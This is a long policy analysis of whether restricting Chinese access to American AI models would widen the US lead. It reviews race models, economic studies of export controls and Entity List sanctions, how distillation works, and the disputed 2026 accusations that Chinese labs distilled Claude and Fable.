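In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms advance until they decide to stop, and each step forward risks a disaster that ruins both. Both stop in time if a firm learns at once that its rival has stopped, but they may continue until disaster strikes if it learns slowly. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, whereas these firms can watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to the situation of two governments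 that deal with each other for years.

In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can speed up or slow down at will. When the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium of the simplest kind is a race. When the risk is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while a firm that is behind keeps racing. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms keep new models private before release, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. A government that withholds its best models to slow a rival may therefore give that rival more reason to race. Neither model includes spillovers, so they can't show how much the rival would lose from being cut off.

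*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The incentive to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level. When the gap is wider, under some conditions the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A restriction that widened the gap could therefore make the leader pause while its rival raced and closed some of the distance.

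### The values that theory leaves open

These models can show which reactions would undo a restriction, but not whether those reactions will happen. Even a perfectly measured gap would not settle the question, because very different conditions produce the same gap. In each row below, the leader gains 14 points a year and the gap has stabilized at 8 points.

| Follower's unaided pace (gF) | Spillovers (s) | Share of follower's progress from spillovers | Gap one year after s halves | Extra points a year that would cancel the restriction |
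|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 86% | 12.2 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 43% | 10.5 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 14% | 8.9 | 1 |

Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through smuggled chips and distillation resembles the first row, while Chan's view that much of their progress is genuine innovation is closer to the third. A steady gap is consistent with both. If the first row is right, a restriction works quickly and is hard to undo. If the third is right, a year of restriction would add less than a month to the lag, and a small extra effort by the rival would cancel that delay.

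To measure s, researchers have to observe copying directly or watch what happens when a channel closes. Either way, they measure only one channel at a time. But downloaded weights, model outputs, publications and hired staff all contribute to s, and a rival that loses one can use the others more.

The reactions are even harder to estimate. Studies of firms hit by export controls can show whether they spent more on research, but higher spending may not raise gF, the follower's pace of improvement. The leader's reaction depends on how much of its research the lost customers would have funded. If AI also speeds up AI research, gL and gF will both rise as models improve, and the gap may never stabilize.

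## Economic studies of export controls on Chinese firms

Economists have studied how export controls affect Chinese firms that lost access to American goods and the American firms that sold to them. Some studies find that the controls led the Chinese firms to do more research, while others find that these firms invented less, shrank or filed weaker patents. The studies agree more about the American firms, which lost money.

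### Comparing firms that a control hit with firms that it missed

Huawei shows why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The telecoms company spent 101.5 billion yuan on research and development (R&D) in 2018, the year before the US government put it on the Entity List, and 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025). Its R&D spending grew by about 12% a year over those four years, down from about 19% a year over the previous three. Data on Huawei alone cannot establish what it would have spent without the sanctions.

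Economists estimate the effect of an export control using difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in firms subject to the control with changes in similar firms that were not. Suppose the first group filed 10 patents a year per firm before the control and 16 afterwards, while the second group went from 8 to 12. The first group gained 6 and the second gained 4, so the estimated effect is 2 more patents a year per firm.

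Comparing changes in firms subject to an export control with changes in other firms works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the control. Economists can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so. The assumption is most plausible when the other firms narrowly escaped the control, and less plausible when a government has targeted a country's most advanced firms, which might have grown differently anyway.

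### When the United States withheld goods

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) studies a US export rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The July 2006 draft covered 77 categories and would have required American sellers to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer had a military use in mind. After hearing objections, officials dropped 18 categories and applied the rule to the other 59 in June 2007. The paper compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported goods in any of the 59 categories with those that had imported goods in some of the 18 but none of the 59.

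The rule cut trade sharply, partly because many American sellers could not tell which buyers had military ties and stopped selling to be safe. The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so sellers elsewhere did not fully replace the lost American supply.

The affected firms then increased their R&D spending by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%, again relative to the comparison group. Patents on the controlled technologies rose by 65.1%, but patents on other subjects also rose by 41.6%, so the firms were doing more than replacing missing parts. Private firms accounted for most of the increase.

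These percentages make the change at a typical firm sound larger than it was. The chance that such a firm filed any patent in a given year rose by only 2.8 percentage points. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, patents on related technologies rose by 361%, but from almost nothing, so the increase was only 0.07 patents per supplier per year. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. A supplier that had invented a good substitute by then was more likely to be selling to an affected firm, which could exaggerate the effect.

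The result for the importing firms is more robust, although officials chose the 18 categories by considering each product's military value and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so the selection was not random. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was one of the two largest controlled categories, and Hayakawa and Yang note that Chinese telecoms and computer makers had a patent boom between 2007 and 2011. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with one of similar size, growth and research record, the increases in patents and inventors remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer distinguishable from chance.

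The affected firms filed more patents, but their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to better technology or higher productivity. The summary published with a popular account of their work, *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China’s Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026), refers to "breakthroughs", but a count of patents cannot establish that there were any.

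### When the United States named firms

The Entity List restricts buyers rather than goods. In practice it covers almost everything under American export rules, and officials usually presume they will refuse a licence. Before 2018 the US government never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added an average of 140 a year, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026).

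A World Bank paper, *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), found that these sanctions reduced invention. It compared firms that joined the list between 2013 and 2019 with unsanctioned firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. The sanctioned firms filed 9.9% fewer patents. The drop was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of quality.

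The entire decline in patent filings came from firms that had American co-inventors before the sanctions. These firms had fewer American co-inventors afterward. Sanctioned firms without such partners filed, if anything, more patents than before. This suggests that losing collaborators did more harm than losing components. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because firms with American partners probably also relied more on American parts and software.

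The strongest sanctioned firms, those in the top tenth of their industry by stock of well-cited patents, lost fewer patents than the rest. So did sanctioned firms in sectors where China was already close to the United States.

Hayakawa and Yang measured R&D spending instead of patents, because a firm can change its budget quickly but may take years to produce a patent. They studied manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. Sanctions had no significant effect on R&D spending. In the first year, the sanctioned companies' total assets fell by about 6%, and their government subsidies rose by about 23%.

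Hayakawa and Yang suspect that some earlier studies mistook a fall in firms' assets for an increase in research. Those studies measured "R&D intensity", which is R&D spending divided by total assets. A company that spends 100 million yuan on research and has assets of 2 billion yuan has an intensity of 5%. If its assets fall by 6% and its research budget stays the same, its intensity rises to 5.3%. The evidence for this explanation is shaky, because the fall in assets disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang tried a second statistical method. The explanation also can't account for every opposing result. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers similar companies from 2017 to 2022, found that sanctions raised patent applications as well as R&D.

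Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found far more damage. In their study, sanctions cut firms' revenue by 58%, their assets by 36% and their workforce by 33% on average over five years. The loss of revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five. Yet the firms' solvency ratio, a sign of whether they can pay their debts, did not change significantly, so they shrank without obviously heading for bankruptcy.

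Albertson and colleagues suggest that restricting what firms could buy reduced their sales so much because their products got worse without American parts, customers saw sanctioned firms as a risk, or the firms could no longer fill their orders. The sample is small. Of 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, only 149 had published enough financial data, including for at least three years after the sanctions. This excluded firms that collapsed, so the true damage could be larger. It could also be smaller, because the study can't account for business that sanctioned firms moved to new companies to escape the controls.

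*Trading Quality for Quantity* (2025) suggests how sanctions could harm Chinese firms even as those firms file more patents. The study covers 2,891 listed Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2023. Sanctioned companies filed about 28% more invention patent applications, but the share that the Chinese patent office granted within 18 months fell by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points, a large drop given an average of about 9%.

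A quick grant suggests quality because a strong application needs fewer rounds of review. It can also reflect official favour, because China has fast-tracked patents in core industries since 2017. The decline in quick grants was concentrated in fields that industrial policy did not support, so some of it may reflect officials' priorities. However, the share of applications that the patent office had granted by mid-2025, whether quickly or slowly, also fell.

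### Gains and losses along the supply chain

Sanctions can badly hurt a Chinese firm without doing much harm to China as a whole. If Huawei loses an order to another Chinese company, a difference-in-differences estimate includes Huawei's loss but not the other company's offsetting gain. If the other company is in the comparison group, the estimate counts the order twice, because the gain widens the measured gap between the two. To judge whether sanctions slow the country, economists also have to study the other Chinese firms they affect.

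Chinese suppliers seem to gain when their customers are sanctioned. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng tracked share prices from ten days before each sanctions announcement to ten days after. Shares in the targets' Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48% more than market movements would predict, and shares in the targets' American suppliers fell by 2.93%. Investors evidently expected the Chinese suppliers to win some of the business the American suppliers lost. The Chinese suppliers and the targets' Chinese competitors later produced more inventions. State-owned companies led this increase, whereas private firms had led the response to the 2007 rule.

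Cao and colleagues used patent citations between fields of technology to trace the effects of sanctions, and found a more mixed pattern. Unsanctioned Chinese firms in the same fields as the targets filed slightly fewer patents. Firms in fields that build on the targets' technology (downstream) also filed fewer, but firms in fields that the targets build on (upstream) filed more. Han, Jiang and Mei's summary of their *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024) likewise reports losses for the targets and downstream firms, and higher productivity and more original inventions upstream. AI developers are downstream of chips, so if they fit this pattern, sanctions on Chinese chip companies would hurt them and encourage Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment.

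The losses of American suppliers are easier to see. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, that a supplier's shares fell by an extra 2.5% when Washington restricted sales to one of its Chinese customers. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion. The suppliers also cut ties with unrestricted Chinese customers, probably because they feared that these customers would pass the goods on to restricted ones. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries, and their revenue, profits and workforce shrank.

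The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, so it does not measure how much research the United States lost. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, but Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that American suppliers produced fewer inventions. Cao and colleagues studied all American firms in the affected fields and found no overall change, but a decline among those that had worked with Chinese inventors. Sanctions clearly hurt some American firms, but it is still uncertain whether they slow American technology as a whole.

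Some of the lost sales went to firms in other countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that the targeted Chinese firms formed ties with new Chinese suppliers, and that their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) reports that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States restricted chip technology. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) projects that American firms would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year of a complete break with China, and that South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion.

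Controls can also reduce trade that they don't cover. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that American firms affected by the 2014 controls on exports to Russia also exported less of their other products, and less to other countries.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the United States restricted | Period | Main effect on Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 categories of goods | 2000–2013 | R&D up 49%, patents up 41% |
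| Cao and colleagues | Sales to named firms | Sanctions of 2013–2019 | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Sales to named firms | 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity* | Sales to named firms | 2015–2023 | Patent applications up 28%, fewer quick grants |
| Albertson and colleagues | Sales to named firms | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, jobs down 33% |

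Part of the answer is that losing access to certain products differs from being blacklisted. The firms affected by the 2007 rule could still buy other American goods and work with American inventors. A firm on the Entity List loses nearly all its American supplies at once, and may also lose partners who could legally have continued working with it.

Studies of the Entity List also disagree, and their results depend on which firms they sample. They will tend to find harm if many of the firms had American co-inventors, but may find a gain if the firms were self-reliant. Firms close to the technological frontier can replace more of what they lose. The average effect across all sanctioned firms therefore depends on which firms Washington sanctioned in the years studied.

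The US government greatly expanded the Entity List after 2018, while it was raising tariffs on Chinese goods and Beijing was paying firms to become self-reliant. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that greater exposure to American tariffs lowered Chinese patent filings. If tariffs hurt sanctioned firms more than the comparison group, researchers could wrongly attribute the tariffs' effect to the Entity List. They could also attribute research that Beijing paid for to the sanctions if subsidies favoured sanctioned firms. Subsidies may be a response to sanctions, though, in which case the estimate should include their effect.

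Patent results are the hardest to compare across these studies. Cao and colleagues counted each invention once, wherever the firm first filed it. *Trading Quality for Quantity* counts applications to the Chinese patent office, which Chinese firms have often filed to collect subsidies or please officials, so the same firm could do worse on the first count and better on the second.

Even an accurate patent count is a poor measure of capability. A firm that spends three years reinventing an American component may earn a dozen patents and end up with the same product it had at the start. The studies provide fairly good evidence that some Chinese firms worked harder after losing access to American goods, but much weaker evidence that the extra work made up for the loss.

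### What carries over to AI models

None of these studies examines the denial of access to a model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models lasted only 18 days, too short for economists to detect its effects in annual accounts and patent records. They would also struggle to find a comparison group, because China has few leading AI developers and a national restriction affects them all at once.

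Some of these reactions should still occur when access to AI models is restricted. Beijing could subsidise AI developers that lose access to American models, as it has apparently subsidised other sanctioned firms, and that would speed up their research. Chinese developers could also gain the customers that American companies turn away, much as Chinese component suppliers did. This second effect is probably small by now, because leading American AI companies already refuse Chinese customers.

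The finding about lost co-inventors suggests that keeping American and Chinese engineers apart could slow Chinese research more than cutting off Chinese access to models would. But Cao and colleagues found that American firms with Chinese partners also filed fewer patents after sanctions, so separating the engineers would not necessarily widen the American lead.

China's leading AI developers are strong firms in a field where China is close to the frontier, the kind of firm that suffered least in the World Bank study. But VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* reports that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on American frontier technology, while American reliance on Chinese inventions is more limited. These developers could therefore still depend on ideas from abroad, even if their products are nearly the best.

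A model also differs from the goods in these studies. A factory that lacks a component may have to stop production, but an AI developer that loses access to Claude can carry on with its own, somewhat weaker model. Losing access could therefore do less harm and create less incentive to find a substitute. But a model, unlike an electrical component, can write research code and generate training data, so losing it might slow research more directly.

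The biggest difference is timing. After the 2007 rule, the share of affected firms doing any research rose over two years, and Liu and colleagues followed the response for six. Cao and colleagues found that the fall in high-technology patents became significant only two years after a firm joined the Entity List. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models would improve by 28 points in two years, more than three times the 8-point gap in the earlier example. AI developers may adapt faster than manufacturers did. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). But we can't infer from a patent response over several years whether a restriction would add three months to China's lag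 or none.

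## Tests of how much a rival gains from another model's outputs

Researchers can study distillation more directly than most other spillovers by training a model on a stronger model's answers and testing what it has learned. The experiments so far suggest that a follower gains a lot this way. Nobody has measured how many months distillation cuts from China's lag.

### How distillation works

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described distillation as a method in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to each possible output. Companies that sell hosted access don't show customers enough of those probabilities for this method to work. Today, distillation usually means training the student on text that the teacher wrote. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much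 does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. **Choose prompts.** The developer collects questions or tasks in an area where its own model is weak, such as fixing errors in a large program.
2. **Collect answers.** The teacher answers each prompt, sometimes several times.
3. **Filter.** The developer throws out wrong, repetitive or badly written answers. A computer can check mathematics and code, while other subjects need a person or another model.
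4. **Fine-tune.** The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce the remaining answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, includes a small example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

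A teacher model can also help train a student model without writing its training data. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model to clean their data by finding duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning errors. They can also use it to grade a student's answers during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ordinary software can check a sum, but judging whether a student has correctly translated a whole program into another programming language takes a very capable grader.

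Training on another model's outputs does not always help a rival. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict.

### Why a developer still needs its own reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts have to come mainly from the model in training. Another model's attempts contain steps that the model in training would rarely take and leave out the mistakes it tends to make. Lambert points out that producing these attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid that computation by buying answers.

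Distilled examples do help a model start reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in 10,000 tries and gets 64 tries at each problem. It will solve fewer than 1% of the problems at least once, which leaves the algorithm almost nothing to reinforce. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in 20, it will solve about 96% of the problems at least once.

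A developer can do without this head start. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model. Training was less efficient and the model less polished, but it learned to reason. Good training problems and reliable checkers, most of which a developer has to build itself, are often scarcer than initial examples.

A teacher model's answers also reveal little about how to build a model that is cheap to run. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. DeepSeek could not have copied this design from an American chatbot's answers.

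### What the comparisons found

The clearest published results come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compiled the scores below. AIME is a mathematics contest for American high school students, MATH is a larger set of competition problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
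|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

These controlled comparisons are from early 2025, and the scores are far below those of current models. They are useful because the students share a teacher and differ mainly in size. Parameters are a model's weights, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its size.

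The 32B student came within three points of its teacher on MATH but trailed by more than nine on GPQA. The smaller students did well on MATH but poorly on the other two tests. The smallest scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Judging by MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of the teacher's ability distillation transfers, especially to small models.

Epoch AI found the same unevenness when it converted the students' scores into compute savings. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several times over on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI warned against relying on either figure, because developers may tune a distilled model to particular tests.

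Two other cases cover a wider range of skills. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. Voters who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although mini models do noticeably worse on questions that depend on recalling facts.

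Epoch AI tentatively suggests that distillation can multiply a follower's effective compute several times across a broad set of skills. That would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. For example, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fourfold gain from distillation would perform like one with 40% of the leader's compute.

Nobody has published a conversion of that gain into months, but a rough one is possible. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year increases its effective compute about 14-fold a year, because chips and algorithms also improve. At that rate, effective compute doubles in three months and grows fivefold in about seven. If distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by between two and five, losing distillation would therefore add three to seven months to the lag. This delay would occur once and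 would not grow each year.

This estimate is probably high, because it assumes that the gain applies to everything a model does and that a rival finds nothing to replace the lost answers. The R1 experiment may also overstate the gain from distillation, because R1 shows its full reasoning and the student models learned from it. OpenAI and Google hide most of their models' reasoning from customers, partly to make distillation harder, so a rival normally learns from less informative text.

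### How much Chinese companies have collected

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence and had traced accounts in DeepSeek's campaign to individual researchers. In a June letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory.

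Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to convert the February figures into a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column below applies his assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company reportedly wanted | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |
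| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering and long tasks | 288–720 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. If the conversion is roughly right, MiniMax and Alibaba therefore collected far more than one round of fine-tuning requires. Lambert thinks the amount in the February disclosure could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data, and Lambert considers ten times as much a reasonable next step.

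He dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. Their token total is probably well below the range in the table, because grading an answer takes far fewer than 10,000 tokens. But it might be nearly as large as the total used in the R1 experiment, in which case his dismissal would be too quick.

CNAS errs in the other direction. It writes that the tokens, even divided among the three companies, would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion used to fine-tune R1. An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as many. The shares were also very unequal, and DeepSeek, which made R1, had the smallest.

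The counts come from Anthropic, which sells the product it accuses others of copying. They are also minimums, because they cover only the campaigns Anthropic detected. CNAS adds that Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning.

These companies collected all this text even though Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so blocks on hosted access can evidently be evaded. Lambert expects distillation to be much harder to stop than chip shipments, and perhaps almost impossible to stop completely. A rival also keeps anything it has already collected, so a better block would protect only the answers of later models.

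### The charge against Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. Six days after the release, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to make K3 and of improperly using Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

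Fable had become publicly available again only on 1 July, after the government's 18-day suspension. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI researchers also rejected the charge, calling it "political" or "reckless". They said that the officials had offered no evidence and that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output.

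The 15-day count excludes the three days in June when Fable was on sale before its suspension. Moonshot had 37 days from Fable's first release, which is still too short for Fable to have shaped K3's pre-training. Epoch AI suggests that a company that immediately knew how to copy a new model would still need about three months for a new training run.

Fine-tuning is quicker. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 4.5 million exchanges in a week, or 45 to 112 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption. It could then have added the best exchanges to the last stage of K3's training. The timing is therefore compatible with some use of Fable's answers.

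Those answers are much less likely to explain K3's performance. Even with the strongest spillovers considered earlier (s = 1.5 a year), a follower would close only about 6% of the gap in 15 days. Moonshot could have learned more from older Claude models, which it had reportedly been querying since 2025, but in that case Fable would not have been the model that mattered most.

In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI repeated the charge in a joint advisory (2026), stating that Moonshot used "significant" Fable data to train K3. The advisory names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". It says distillation let the companies develop models much faster and more cheaply, but does not estimate how much time they saved.

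The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 appeared. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but then the list does not explain how DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025.

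China rejected the advisory the next day, according to Associated Press (2026). Its Ministry of Commerce had already answered the charge against K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said the accusation had no evidence or legal basis and ignored how soon the Chinese models had appeared after the American ones. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

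The ministry named no such companies. The best-known case of an American company borrowing from a Chinese one is Composer 2, a coding model that the maker of Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Fudan University cites Cursor's statement that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had published, so the case shows that American developers benefit from Chinese work, but not that they distil Chinese models.

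Chinese officials were less absolute in private. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese officials made no concrete promises.

### Whether distillation is decisive

CNAS calls unauthorised distillation a "strategic threat" and argues that Washington has enough evidence to act without waiting for exact measurements. It reasons in part that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much effort on something that didn't work.

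This shows that distillation is worth its price, which may be low. At $25 per million tokens, for example, 400 billion tokens would cost $10 million. CNAS itself estimates that a leading training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company would pay $10 million for even a modest improvement in its model.

CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who has said that Chinese companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also quotes the Shanghai Jiao Tong team that distilled o1, which warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. These remarks suggest that distillation is common and that some Chinese researchers worry about it, but not that progress would stall without it.

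American laboratories pay companies such as Scale AI for expert-written data and training problems, while China's equivalent industry is small. CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese developers depend on American models, but it could equally be a sign that they prefer the cheaper source. China has plenty of mathematicians, doctors and engineers who could write such data, and developers would have more reason to hire them if the outputs of American models became hard to get. Hiring them would cost more and take time to organise, so blocking access to those outputs could still delay Chinese developers.

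CNAS is most persuasive on how gains spread. Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can distil the Chinese one without dealing with an American company. A few successful campaigns could therefore help a whole industry. This also weakens any later block, because Chinese companies would already have a good Chinese model to distil.

Lambert accepts that distillation helps and that Anthropic is right to worry, but he doesn't think distillation is crucial to Chinese companies' post-training results. He sees it mainly as a way to buy compute. A lab with money but too few chips can pay an American company to generate training data on American chips. This would explain why Chinese companies distil so much even though their own methods are good. He also thinks stronger limits on chip sales would hold them back more than limits on distillation.

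On this view, distillation partly offsets the chip controls. Anthropic also says that distillation makes the controls look weaker than they are, because observers see Chinese models improve and wrongly conclude that clever engineering has defeated the controls, when the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It doesn't say how large that part is. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

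Officials and developers also disagree. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the American one supports sanctions and the Chinese one protects the companies' reputation.

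They also disagree about what would happen if a block worked. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports White House science adviser Kratsios's argument that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. Fudan University expects Chinese developers to face higher costs and a shortage of good synthetic data at first, then to do more original research. In the gap equation, Kratsios expects s to fall and the follower's own pace, gF, to stay low, while Fudan expects gF to rise in response.

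A student model may be able to surpass its teacher. At one point Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude Opus, partly because, according to Lambert, Anthropic had distilled Sonnet so well from internal versions of Opus. A rival that combines several teachers' answers with good reinforcement learning could in principle overtake any one of those teachers. Lambert thinks Chinese companies are unlikely to pass the American frontier this way, but he doesn't rule it out.

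### Why nobody has measured the effect on the lag

To measure how much distillation has helped a particular model, researchers would have to train it twice, with and without the distilled data, and keep everything else the same. They could then check when frontier models first performed as well as each version. If the version with distilled data matched the frontier of six months ago and the version without it matched the frontier of nine months ago, distillation would have shortened the lag by three months.

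Outsiders can't test how much a Chinese company gains from distilling American models. According to CNAS, they would need the company's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, which are scattered across several American providers. Some base models are public, but the training data are not. A full-scale test would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and its result might soon be out of date, because using a teacher model to grade tasks of 10 million tokens could have a very different effect from using it to grade tasks of 10,000.

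Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how much a rival gains from another model's outputs. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software engineering tests than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern if Chinese companies had distilled coding skills from Claude, but also, as CNAS acknowledges, if they had put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for. The think tank SCSP, which also favours action against distillation, similarly concedes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that "convergence does not establish causation."

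Even a perfect comparison of models trained with and without distilled data would overstate what a restriction achieves. A Chinese company that lost access to Claude could still distill from another American model, an older collection of answers or a strong Chinese model such as K3. It would lose only the difference between the best source and the next best one available, and that difference shrinks as Chinese models approach the frontier.

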